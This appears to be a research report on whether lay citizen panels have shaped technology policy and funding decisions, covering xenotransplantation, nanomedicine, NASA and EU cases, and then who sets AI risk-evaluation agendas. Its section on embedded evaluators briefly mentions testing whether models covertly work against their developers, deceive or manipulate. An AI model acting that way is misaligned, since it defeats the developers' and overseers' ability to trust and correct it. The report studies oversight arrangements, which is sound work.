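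The Danish Board had more experience with lay panels than anyone, but it did not hold one on xenotransplantation, which caused little controversy in Denmark. Denmark still adopted a moratorium. Because Danish authorities could be cautious about a new biotechnology without a lay panel's advice, it is harder to credit Denmark's earlier panels with the restrictions that followed them.

Hansen and Allansdottir (2011), in *Assessing the impacts of citizen participation in science governance*, looked for a pattern with qualitative comparative analysis, a method for sets of cases too small for ordinary statistics. The researcher lists the conditions that might matter and records whether each one was present in each case. A table then shows which combinations of conditions go with which outcome. Finally, the researcher uses Boolean algebra to remove any condition that makes no difference. Suppose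 that countries with a politicised issue (P) and a vigilant public (V) restrict a technology both with a participatory assessment (A) and without one (a). With the plus sign meaning "or", the two combinations reduce to a shorter one:

PVA + PVa = PV(A + a) = PV

The assessment drops out because the restriction follows either way.

Hansen and Allansdottir had expected participatory assessments to contribute to restrictive policies, but found that they did not. A combination of politicisation and public vigilance mattered most. *Decision-making on Complex and Sensitive Issues* (Lang and Griessler, 2013) documents the project's final workshop, where Janus Hansen said that governments held assessments where xenotransplantation was already controversial or where people expected it to become so. A panel may therefore be a sign of the political pressure that leads to restrictions rather than a cause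 of them.

The method has limits with so few cases. Three yes-or-no conditions give 8 combinations and five give 32, so most will have no country in them. A table that records only whether a panel met also leaves out when it met. Hansen told the workshop that the analysis could not establish a direct effect on policy.

### Why nobody could establish a direct effect

The timing was wrong in two of the three countries. In the Netherlands, the health minister at first favoured a permissive policy. Parliament demanded a public debate, and she responded with a public consultation. Parliament's demand may have helped make the final policy more cautious, but the government adopted that policy before the consultation's results were available. The organisers also had no concrete plan for getting the results to policymakers.

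The Swiss case presents a similar problem. In 1999, the two chambers of parliament disagreed over a government bill that would have banned xenotransplantation in principle, and they eventually chose to allow it subject to authorisation (Griessler 2012, *One size fits all?*). The Swiss panel, called a PubliForum, met in 2000 with 28 citizens, and a majority approved of this approach. The panel's report therefore matches Swiss law, but Griessler concluded that the main decisions had come first and that the panel mostly legitimised them. Some details may still have been open, since Sergio Bellucci of TA-Swiss, which organised the panel, told the workshop that about ten years passed between its first study in 1998 and a law coming into force.

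Canada is the most promising case, because its government said it would decide nothing until the public consultation was over. The consultation advised against trials, and none took place. But the government never officially stated its policy, so researchers have no decision to trace. The government may also have had no proposals to decide on. Mariachiara Tallacchini, a legal scholar at the workshop, said that nobody had submitted a proposal for a trial in Canada since then.

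Xenotransplantation research was shrinking everywhere. Annika Tibell, a transplant surgeon who had taken part in international policymaking, described how research slowed once scientists began to worry about pig viruses. The work was also very expensive. Imutran, a leading company, had spent about half of its funds on precautions against infection. Canada might well have had no trials even without consulting the public. The consultation may also have discouraged companies from applying, but only interviews with those companies could settle the matter.

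### Experts had already defined the problem

Panels also came after a few influential reports, published between 1996 and the end of the decade, had defined how governments understood the problem. Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics set out the ethical questions, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, treated xenotransplantation largely as a medical and economic matter. The OECD also brought officials, scientists and companies together to share information. Anne Loeber, a member of the project, told the workshop that traces of the OECD's work appeared in every case study.

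The same officials and scientists met repeatedly at the OECD, the World Health Organization and the Council of Europe, and came to hold similar ideas about policy. Supporters of xenotransplantation dominated most of the international work, and opponents had little part in it. National governments then treated the resulting reports as authoritative. According to CIT-PART, this put dissenting views at a disadvantage before any national debate began.

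The experts' framing affected which questions seemed worth asking. If experts present the problem as a shortage of organs and the main danger as infection, the obvious task is to make transplants safe. Whether to use animals in this way, or pursue the technology at all, seems like a separate question that can wait. In Latvia, people saw xenotransplantation as a choice between a patient and a doctor, which left the public nothing to discuss. Experts also predicted, wrongly, that trials on patients were imminent, which made the issue seem urgent and encouraged regulators to decide before a panel could finish its work. AI developers could put a panel in a similar position by publishing a list of risks and a release date before the panel met.

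### Why an institutional home mattered

Of the three, Switzerland's panel had the best access to decision-makers. TA-Swiss, a small technology assessment organisation then linked to parliament, made the responsible ministry a co-organiser and gave it a seat on the advisory boards. It also included critics of the technology. The panel presented its report to members of parliament, the ministry and the Swiss Academy of Science. Two years before the panel met, TA-Swiss had published an expert study, which members of parliament discussed and the ministry cited at length. Hansen said the organisations behind the other two assessments were more marginal and found it harder to have an effect.

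Griessler compares Switzerland with Austria to explain why such links worked. Both are small, wealthy democracies with a technology assessment institute connected to an academy of sciences, so having an institute cannot explain the difference. Swiss voters can overturn a law in a referendum, and they usually vote on two to four laws and about six constitutional changes a year. One interviewee said that "the entire Swiss political system is intended to avoid a referendum". A panel gives Swiss politicians an early sign of what voters might accept, which gives them a practical reason to listen.

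In Austria, civil servants usually draft a law and negotiate it privately with other ministries, employers and unions. Parliament and the public see it after most of the bargaining is over. Social scientists organised most Austrian panels as experiments, and the people drafting and negotiating laws had no use for the results. Austrians did change policy on GM crops in the late 1990s, but through protest and one of the largest popular petitions in the country's history.

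Institutional connections matter for experts too. Expert assessments of xenotransplantation had a strong effect in Denmark, Britain and the OECD, a weaker or mixed one in the European Commission and the Holy See, and no direct effect in Italy, Latvia and Sweden. CIT-PART attributes the differences partly to where the advisers sat, what mandate they had, how formally they were connected to policymaking, and how competent and independent people thought they were. Still, no lay panel in these cases demonstrably had the strong effect that some experts did.

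The Swiss panel's good connections got its report to the right people and secured a friendly response, but they could not give the panel influence over decisions that parliament had already made.

### How strong is the case for indirect effects?

CIT-PART's researchers argued that an assessment can matter even if no law changes, and recommended that governments hold more of them. In their view, all three assessments had made the public more aware of xenotransplantation, changed relations between the groups involved, helped to define the issue and given some participants' claims more authority. *Stop looking up the ladder* (2011) sets out the reasoning. Early studies looked for effects on the state and later ones looked in more places, but both missed how a panel might change the relationships between those places. A panel could, for example, give an animal welfare group standing that it later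 uses in parliament.

The idea is reasonable, and the Swiss organisers did bring critics into the process. But some of the project's own evidence counts against the broader claims. Griessler found that the Swiss results apparently did not reach the general public and that policymakers noticed the panel more than the media did. According to the final report, the three assessments moved beyond a narrow scientific view of the issue, but Loeber told the workshop that even formal participation had not challenged the dominant framing. In the Netherlands, a small group opposed to xenotransplantation struggled to get its view acknowledged.

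Legitimacy is the best-supported of these effects, but the least useful to someone who wants a panel to change an agenda. The Swiss panel made an existing policy look more acceptable. Tallacchini argued that consultations have become a common way to make controversial technologies seem normal. Her example was New Zealand, which held a fairly controlled consultation so that a company could run a trial without criticism.

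The claims also lack a comparison. Sweden ran a full information campaign on xenotransplantation without a participatory assessment, and Britain consulted the public extensively. To show that panels raised awareness or changed relationships, the researchers would need evidence that these things happened less in Sweden and Britain. Otherwise, almost any well-run public event would count as a success. *Objectives and evaluation of public participation and engagement in science and technology* (2022) argues more broadly that so little research evaluates public participation that its advocates have not met even a minimal burden of proof. It adds that the costs of participation are higher than they appear and may fall disproportionately on people who are already disadvantaged.

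Canada provides the most concrete evidence of an indirect effect. Jones and Einsiedel's *Institutional policy learning and public consultation* examines what Canadian institutions learned from the 2001 consultation. According to CIT-PART, Health Canada planned the exercise carefully, evaluated it afterwards and then made public consultation a routine tool. This change in how the ministry sought the public's views is more specific than a general rise in awareness, but there is no comparable evidence that the consultation changed which transplants the ministry would allow.

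## When have panels changed what a research funder or agency paid for?

The best evidence that lay deliberation changed what a funder paid for comes from Britain in 2008, when a research council consulted the public before deciding which kinds of nanomedicine to support. The public's ranking probably affected the choice. NASA's selection of an asteroid mission in 2015 and the European Commission's call for waste research in 2013 are weaker cases. Each of these exercises informed a single pending funding decision, whereas participants in state and federal projects in the United States ranked whole fields of risk. The three exercises are therefore the closest historical match to an evaluator deciding which tests to pay for.

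### Nanotechnology for healthcare, 2008

In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), Britain's lead public funder of nanotechnology, was preparing a £15 million call for proposals on nanotechnology in medicine and healthcare. The call was one of its "grand challenges", which paid for large interdisciplinary projects aimed at a social need. The possible applications were so varied that the council decided to limit the call to one or two areas. *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, an article on Soft Machines, the blog of Richard Jones, a physicist who advised the council, is the fullest account of how it chose them.

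Normally the council would have relied on experts. It had a Strategic Advisory Team of about a dozen nanotechnology specialists from universities and industry, and it also consulted academics, doctors and healthcare companies. These consultations narrowed the options to six. The council's Societal Issues Panel, which advised on the social and ethical aspects of research, then backed a proposal to ask the public about the six options before the council settled the scope of the call.

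The research firm BMRB ran the workshops in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea in spring 2008. In each city, a group of 22 people selected for demographic balance met twice. The 88 participants had written materials approved by an expert steering committee and could talk to scientists and social scientists. Council staff also attended, which many participants took as a sign that the council was serious.

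Soft Machines' *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (2008), which Jones first published in a scientific journal, reports a clear order of preference.

| Option | How participants saw it | In the call? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and early diagnosis | First choice: gives people information they can use to change how they live | Yes |
| Targeted drug delivery | Second choice: treats serious disease with fewer side effects | Yes |
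| Theranostics | Greatest misgivings: takes control away from the patient | No |
| Drug discovery | Lukewarm: seemed to benefit drug companies | No |
| Control of bacteria and viruses, for example with special surfaces | Lower priority | No |
| Materials for regenerative medicine | Lower priority | No |

Theranostics combines diagnosis and therapy in one device, which might sit inside the body, read chemical levels and release a drug automatically. The participants strongly supported nanomedicine and thought that too much caution could make the field stagnate, but they disliked the loss of control that theranostics involved. Jones told Corbyn (2008), in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, that scientists were excited by the idea but the public thought it meant "giving over too much control to a gadget". Supporters saw it differently, and Fisher, Boenink and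 colleagues (2012) list patient empowerment among the benefits they expected. Laboratory evidence could not have settled which view the council should prefer, so lay people had something to add.

The advisory team made the final recommendation, using both the workshop results and the expert consultations. It chose the public's top two options, and the council announced the call in June.

### Did the public halt research?

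That August, Corbyn reported in *Times Higher Education* that the council had declined to fund some nanotechnology research, "based to a large extent on public objections", in what was thought to be the first such case. Liam Blackwell, the council's senior manager for nanotechnology, replied in a letter that the council had only set priorities for one call. He said it still accepted proposals in every area of nanotechnology within its remit and would judge them on quality.

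Jones also objected to the headline. In the comments under Soft Machines' *What the public think about nanomedicine*, he called it the opposite of the truth, because the public had supported nanomedicine and the call's budget had not changed. The magazine's editor, Ann Mroz, replied that the article itself made clear the decision concerned a single programme.

The two sides disagreed more about emphasis than about facts. "Halted" was wrong, since theranostics researchers could still apply for ordinary grants. But they could no longer compete for £15 million that the council might otherwise have opened to theranostics, so the allocation did change. Similarly, when an evaluator leaves a risk out of this year's programme, others can still study it, but the evaluator's money and staff go to other work.

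The dialogue does well on the first three tests of influence. The council received the results in time, it responded, and the call matched the public's preferences exactly. Wilkins (2011), in a presentation on nanomedicine, counted ten EPSRC grants worth £16.2 million in 2008. These are probably the projects the call paid for, because the sum is very close to its budget. Jack Stilgoe, of the think tank Demos, told Corbyn that the real test would come later, when people could see how different the projects looked. Blackwell promised to tell applicants and reviewers about the participants' concerns, which might have affected the projects as well as the topics.

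But the effect was narrow, and there is no sign that it lasted beyond this call. Jones did not expect the council to consult the public on every funding decision, because the exercise had been expensive and slow. The research council for the biological sciences, which had paid for Britain's 1994 consensus conference, ran a similar exercise four years later, also as a pilot. It published the results as Ipsos MORI's *Public views on strategic priorities for Basic Bioscience Underpinning Health* (2012).

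It is harder to say what the council would have done without the workshops. Diagnosis and drug delivery were already major lines of work in nanomedicine, and a dozen specialists could easily have chosen them unprompted. The advisers were therefore probably more likely to match the public's top two than if they had picked two of the six options at random, which would have produced a match about 7% of the time (one of 15 possible pairs).

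Theranostics provides better evidence because it excited scientists but worried the public, so it was the option on which the workshops were most likely to change the advisers' minds. Jones saw the decision from the inside and wrote that the dialogue had "a significant impact" on it. He also told Corbyn that the results had given the council something to think about that "was not obvious". He sat on the dialogue's steering committee, so he was not a neutral witness, but he also denied that the decision rested purely on what the public wanted. It is more likely than not that the workshops helped to keep theranostics out of the call. There is less reason to think that they helped to get early diagnosis and drug delivery included. A ranking by the advisory team from before the workshops would settle both points.

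### NASA's asteroid forums, 2014

In 2013 NASA asked outsiders for ideas about its Asteroid Initiative, a set of plans for finding dangerous asteroids and sending astronauts to visit one. Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST), a network of universities, science museums and think tanks, proposed citizen forums. NASA paid $196,908 for them, according to Arizona State University's *A Participatory Technology Assessment of NASA's Asteroid Initiative*. The account of what followed comes mainly from *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* (2023), by Mahmud Farooque, who coordinated ECAST, and Jason Kessler, who ran the part of the initiative that hired it.

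The forums became relevant to a NASA decision almost by accident. The agency was planning the Asteroid Redirect Mission, which would bring asteroid material into orbit around the moon for astronauts to study. A spacecraft would either capture a whole asteroid about ten metres across (Option A) or pick a boulder off a much larger one (Option B). When Kessler's team told colleagues about the forums, NASA's leaders asked for earlier dates so that the results would be ready before the agency chose. ECAST moved the forums from December 2014 to November.

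The topic was narrower than ECAST had first intended. It had drafted broad questions about the whole initiative, but NASA's programme leaders read them as an attack on the mission, which scientists were already disputing. Kessler's team decided to focus on how to capture an asteroid and leave out the reasons for doing so. The participants could therefore help NASA choose between two versions of the mission, but nobody asked them whether it was worth the money.

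*Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) describes the design. Ninety-eight people met in Phoenix on 8 November and 88 in Boston a week later. The organisers matched them to the population of each state and limited the number of space enthusiasts, whose views NASA already knew. Participants received background material in advance, watched a planetarium show and short videos, and then talked at tables of six to eight with a trained facilitator. NASA experts answered technical questions. The day's four sessions covered detecting asteroids, deflecting them, choosing between Options A and B, and travelling to Mars.

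Option B won 76% of the 179 votes on the mission. Participants thought it gave NASA more control over which asteroid to use and was more likely to help defend the Earth. Its share ranged from 91% in Boston to 62% in Phoenix, so if NASA had held only one forum, its impression of public support would have depended heavily on the city. Tomblin and colleagues warn that the forums were never meant to measure American opinion statistically.

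ECAST delivered an interim report on 1 December 2014. NASA was due to announce its choice later that month but postponed the announcement. It chose Option B in March 2015.

### What NASA officials said about the forums

NASA said in August 2015 that managers had seen the forum results before they chose, according to SpaceRef's *Innovative Study Supports Asteroid Initiative, Journey To Mars*. The officials who spoke to Farooque and Kessler's project years later differed in emphasis on whether the results influenced the choice. Kessler said his team understood that the results were not part of the final decision criteria, although the leadership had asked for a summary as additional information. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, recalled that the agency had been struggling to decide. He would not call public support the deciding factor, but said it was "definitely maybe what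 pushed it over the threshold".

Kessler's account deserves more weight on this point. He had championed the forums and had an incentive to claim they had changed the decision, yet he placed them outside the formal criteria. Johnson's statement comes closest to insider confirmation, but he hedged it heavily and made it about eight years after the event. He also said he had expected the public to choose B, because his colleagues thought it the most logical approach.

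There was also a sufficient technical case for B. Robert Lightfoot, the senior official who made the choice, told SpaceNews that B offered more targets because a large asteroid would have many boulders. SpaceNews also reported that he told a symposium the day after the announcement that Option A did not have many candidates. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Chooses Plucky Option B for Asteroid Redirect Mission* gives his other reasons, including a chance to practise deflecting an asteroid and technology that would be more useful for Mars. He also mentioned outside interest in B, but this came from organisations that had answered a NASA request for information. The forums were not among the reasons listed.

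By mid-December Lightfoot already found B more intriguing, according to The Planetary Society's *NASA Delays Asteroid Redirect Mission Concept Selection until 2015* (2014), and there were rumours that NASA had chosen it. ECAST's interim report had arrived about two weeks earlier, so it could have contributed to this preference. B cost about $100 million more than A, and evidence of public support may have made the extra cost easier to defend. But NASA would probably have chosen B without the forums, which at most helped to settle a close decision.

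The result lasted only until 2017, when NASA cancelled the initiative. NASA has not repeated the experiment. Farooque says that other federal science agencies have since supported much larger public forums without using them to inform programme decisions. A critical blog post, Taming Complexity's *Why NASA's Asteroid Redirect Mission Failed*, argues that the forums were well run but tacked on to an existing process. That description is fair, because the forums could not question the mission itself, which critics had doubted all along.

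At the forums, 88% of participants wanted telescopes in space to look for asteroids, and many were disappointed that NASA was doing so little to defend the Earth. But NASA's budget for observing near-Earth objects was already growing, so any later increase could have continued that trend rather than resulted from the forums. Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its Asteroid Initiative* puts the budget at about $20 million in 2012 and $40 million in 2014, with a request for $50 million in 2015.

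### VOICES and the European call for waste research, 2013

VOICES was far larger, and its funder made a stronger promise. The European Commission agreed in advance to use the results in setting research priorities on urban waste. *Toward a Socially Desirable EU Research and Innovation Agenda on Urban Waste* (2018), by researchers at the Athena Institute in Amsterdam who analysed the results, reports that 992 people took part in 100 focus groups across the 27 countries it covered. Recruiting agencies selected participants for variety in age, education, housing and other characteristics.

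VOICES was a borderline case of a lay deliberative panel, because each group of about ten met for only three hours and saw a moderator's slides instead of hearing expert witnesses. Participants discussed how they dealt with their rubbish, proposed ideas for a society with almost no waste, and then allocated imaginary money with three stickers worth a million euros each. Unlike the British workshops, the groups had no fixed list of options, and they produced more than 350 ideas.

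The ideas then went through several stages. Watermeyer and Rowe observed the most important one, a two-day meeting in Brussels in June 2013, and describe it in *The Second VOICES Evaluation Report* (2014). The organisers had somewhat hastily recruited nine experts to turn the public's ideas into research topics. The ideas covered more than 30 large sheets of paper on a wall, and each expert had about an hour to read them and mark twenty of them with stickers. The group dropped ideas mainly because something similar was already happening or because they seemed unrealistic. It sorted the remaining 95 into seven clusters and eventually produced 19 research issues. Some experts had little respect for the ideas, and one said afterwards that many were nonsense and belonged in the bin.

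European Commission officials were already drafting the call when they received the 19 issues, which they found largely consistent with their own drafts. They told the evaluators that VOICES had identified new areas for research, but that its suggestions would have been easier to include if they had arrived sooner. The Commission adopted the call on 10 December 2013 as part of *Climate action, environment, resource efficiency and raw materials* (2013).

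### What entered the waste call?

The European Commission cited VOICES in five of the call's seven topics. In a letter to participants, the Commission said that staff had used their ideas to draft the call and that the five topics should receive about €116 million. The project's own *Final Report Summary*, on the EU research database CORDIS, gives the same sum as a sign of the project's significance.

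The €116 million figure is the full budget of every topic that cites VOICES, so it would be the same if the public had altered only one line in each. PolSCA's *Waste*, a briefing from a Polish science office, lists the budget of every topic in the call, which was worth €131 million over two years. The five topics that cite VOICES add up to exactly €116 million. The largest item, €44 million for turning one industry's waste into another's raw material, fit a priority that the Commission had published in 2012.

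The call refers to six themes, including "policy" and "waste treatment / management". Watermeyer and Rowe saw these references as evidence that officials had clearly carried the public's contributions through to the final text, but the themes are so broad that it would be difficult to write a call on waste without matching several of them.

A better check is to look for ideas that the Commission did not already have. The project's summary separates findings that matched existing EU priorities, such as less packaging and easier recycling, from new ones. The new findings were about convenience in the home (including bins that help to sort rubbish), rewards for separating waste, better public information, and chips and apps to encourage recycling. The passages of the call that refer to VOICES include incentives and education, but not household sorting devices. Incentives and education are therefore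 the best candidates for ideas that VOICES added, though both are common in environmental policy and officials could have thought of them unaided. Their drafts from before June 2013 would show whether they had.

The evidence that the Commission received and responded to VOICES's findings is clearer than for almost any earlier panel, but the evidence that they changed how it spent its money is very weak. VOICES may have affected the wording of some topics and encouraged applicants to study consumer behaviour as well as technology. It is unlikely to have redirected anything close to €116 million.

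### Conditions for moving an allocation

In the two cases where a panel most plausibly affected a decision, the decision had not yet been made. EPSRC had not settled on its one or two areas, and NASA was still studying two designs. The Swiss panel on animal transplants met only after parliament had made the main decisions. VOICES was in between, because officials had already drafted much of the call but could still change it.

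The panels also had a named decision-maker who could act on their answers. EPSRC's advisory team recommended the scope of the call, and Lightfoot chose the mission. At VOICES, however, analysts, outside experts and officials each handled the ideas in turn, and any of them could drop an idea without having to explain why to the public. A single decision-maker also makes a panel's influence easier to trace, because researchers know whom to ask.

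A deadline mattered because it forced the organisers to deliver usable results. ECAST finished analysing the mission options within about two weeks of the Boston forum and left the rest of its findings for later. It also found that NASA's specialists wanted the participants' reasons as well as the vote, so it reconstructed those reasons from each table's notes. The Dutch consultation on animal transplants produced its results too late for the government's decision.

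Finally, the funder could accept every option on the list. EPSRC's six areas came from its own consultations, so no result could embarrass it, and NASA had developed both of its designs. This was probably the main reason officials were willing to listen, since an organisation that is nearly indifferent between its options gives up little by letting the public decide. But it also limited what the public could change. None of the three exercises altered the total budget or called the programme's existence into question.

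People inside the organisation had to want the exercise as well. Kessler had a budget, support from NASA's leadership and a mandate to try unusual collaborations, and he spent much of his time reassuring colleagues. Scholars who responded to his article in *Boundary-Pushing Citizen Engagement* (Issues in Science and Technology) credited the link he provided between the agency's own process and an outside group. Relying on that link also made the arrangement fragile, because it depended on one official's role and willingness to take risks.

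These conditions rest on a handful of cases, and nobody has tested them by varying one at a time. They also conflict with one reason for holding a panel, that lay people may name a risk experts have missed. EPSRC's participants could reject theranostics but could not add a seventh option. VOICES let people propose anything, but experts and officials then removed most of what did not fit their plans. A funder that wants the public both to raise new risks and to influence what it funds would have to consult them before listing the options and again before choosing among them.

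## Who decides now which AI risks are evaluated?

AI developers largely decide which AI risks are evaluated, because they choose the tests for their own models and control outsiders' access to unreleased ones. Governments, outside evaluators and academics can add risks to the agenda, but each controls only part of it. None of the arrangements described here includes a lay panel. A panel on AI would have to choose which of at least six kinds of decision-maker to persuade, whereas the British nanomedicine workshops of 2008 had to persuade only one research council.

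| Decision-maker | How a risk gets added | Who pays for testing | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Executives revise the safety framework, or staff add a test before a release | The developer | The framework and selected results |
| Government institutes | Ministers and officials set priorities | Taxpayers | Selected reports |
| Outside evaluators | The evaluator proposes a topic, and the developer agrees to give access | Often donors, with computing from the developer | Reports, after any redactions |
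| EU code of practice | Officials update the code, or a developer identifies a further risk | The developer | The code itself |
| California law | Legislators amend the law | The developer | Developers' frameworks |
| Academics | Any research team builds a test | Universities and research funders | Usually the test and its method |

### Company frameworks and the law

A developer's main list of risks is in its safety framework, the company's policy for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the twelve frameworks that companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. A framework typically names a few areas of risk, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes what the company will do if a model reaches one. A developer can also test for other risks, but its framework doesn't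 commit it to any response if the results are bad.

It is often unclear who makes the final decisions. Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell who could make or veto these decisions. This is a problem for a panel, which needs to know whom to persuade.

The law has made company frameworks more important, but companies still control them. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must manage "systemic" risks, which *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) summarises as severe, Union-wide threats to public health, safety, democracy or the environment. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice and sending a framework to the EU's AI Office. The code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN)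 weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. The list is open in principle, but signatories themselves are responsible for looking for other risks.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, so detailed commitments carry more legal risk than vague ones. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk that a chatbot makes millions of people slightly lonelier would not meet this definition, however large the total harm.

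### Government institutes and academics

Government institutes test some models before release. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that the British and American institutes had helped check its o3 model for key risks, along with the independent evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. The institutes needed early access from OpenAI for this, but their priorities also depend on politics. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. If a minister had committed to listen to a panel, the panel could, in principle, get a risk added just as directly.

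Academics have the most freedom to add a risk. Any team can build a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, but nobody has to use it. Prandi and colleagues checked the public documents of five leading developers for benchmarks. All five developers had used MMLU, a general knowledge test, but only two had used BBQ, which tests for social bias, and two had used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A panel could more easily persuade a university to create a test than persuade a developer to act on the results.

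### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause serious harm while a company is still using it internally. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their companies.

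Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR, a nonprofit, would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received Anthropic equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can require redactions.

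These redactions can be extensive. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain how they depended on the missing material. It also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An embedded evaluator can challenge a developer's judgement about a risk that is already being evaluated.

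Getting a new risk onto the list is harder, as the arrangements at OpenAI illustrate. In September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations:

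- Apollo Research is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers, with six staff for four months, as *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
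- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

All four projects are about whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) let METR set its own priorities, but only "within the selected run". A panel worried about children's emotional dependence on chatbots would need to influence the scope before the agreement was signed, because it would gain little by persuading METR afterwards.

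Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant more access and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests the company refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the same.

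Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing. METR also refuses payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Evaluators do not need an invitation to assess models that anyone can download, and METR has assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without their involvement.

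People also disagree about who should be trusted with this work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long treated catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. An evaluator's background may affect which risks seem worth measuring, though it does not make the measurements wrong.

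### What the lists leave out

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published the most detailed study of what developers commit to evaluating. They scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed the results. Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four areas of risk. Most did not explain their choice, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi company G42 scored above 10% for justifying what they had left out. Every company scored between 0 and 10% on finding new kinds of risk.

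The study assessed written commitments, so a company with good but undocumented practices would score badly. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour without a fixed script, but the researchers gave credit only for what was in its then-current framework. The study also predates Anthropic's revised framework of February 2026, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework. The finding about new risks is still strong because it was nearly uniform. The study's own standard was narrow in that it suggested four areas for a developer to cover (CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research), so a company could get full marks for coverage without considering loneliness or discrimination.

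Academic tests show a similar pattern. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 safety benchmarks by how aware people were of a risk and how well they understood it.

| Type of risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known and well understood | Bias, tested with fixed templates | 170 |
| Anticipated but poorly understood | New ways to get around a model's safeguards | 33 |
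| Documented elsewhere but rarely tested as a safety problem | Greater harm to vulnerable groups | 5 |
| Unforeseen | Herding among several AI systems | 2 |

The first group makes up 81% of the total. Some imbalance is inevitable, because it is hard to write a test for a risk that nobody has thought of. But researchers in other fields had already documented the problems in the third group, so lack of knowledge cannot explain why so few safety benchmarks included them. A lay panel may be more useful for finding such problems than for finding entirely unforeseen risks, since its members could point out a known harm that specialists had assigned to another field. The review also found that only 34% of the benchmarks explicitly stated their blind spots.

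### Why counting questions is misleading

Prandi and colleagues tried to measure coverage by counting questions. They used an AI model to match each of 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU code. They first checked the model against human experts on 597 questions. Agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then decided which capabilities and tendencies were relevant to each of the code's four systemic risks.

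| Systemic risk | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

Manipulation has by far the most questions in these figures, but only 642 of them, 0.3% of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. More than 100,000 were counted because a wrong answer could be a hallucination, or made-up information. Most of those came from MMLU, which repurposes academic and professional exams. Another 56,249 are about bias, almost all from BBQ. The figure for loss of control is also inflated, since all but 31 of its 844 questions are about misalignment and mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

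The counts can also understate effort. The researchers selected six mostly general benchmarks and left out a specialised biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic had both used. The counts also omit developers' private tests. A few specialists who spend weeks checking whether a model can help someone grow a virus may produce a single result, while a programmer can generate thousands of bias questions by changing the names in a template. Money, staff time and the power to delay a release would be much better measures of an evaluation agenda, but developers rarely report them separately for each risk.

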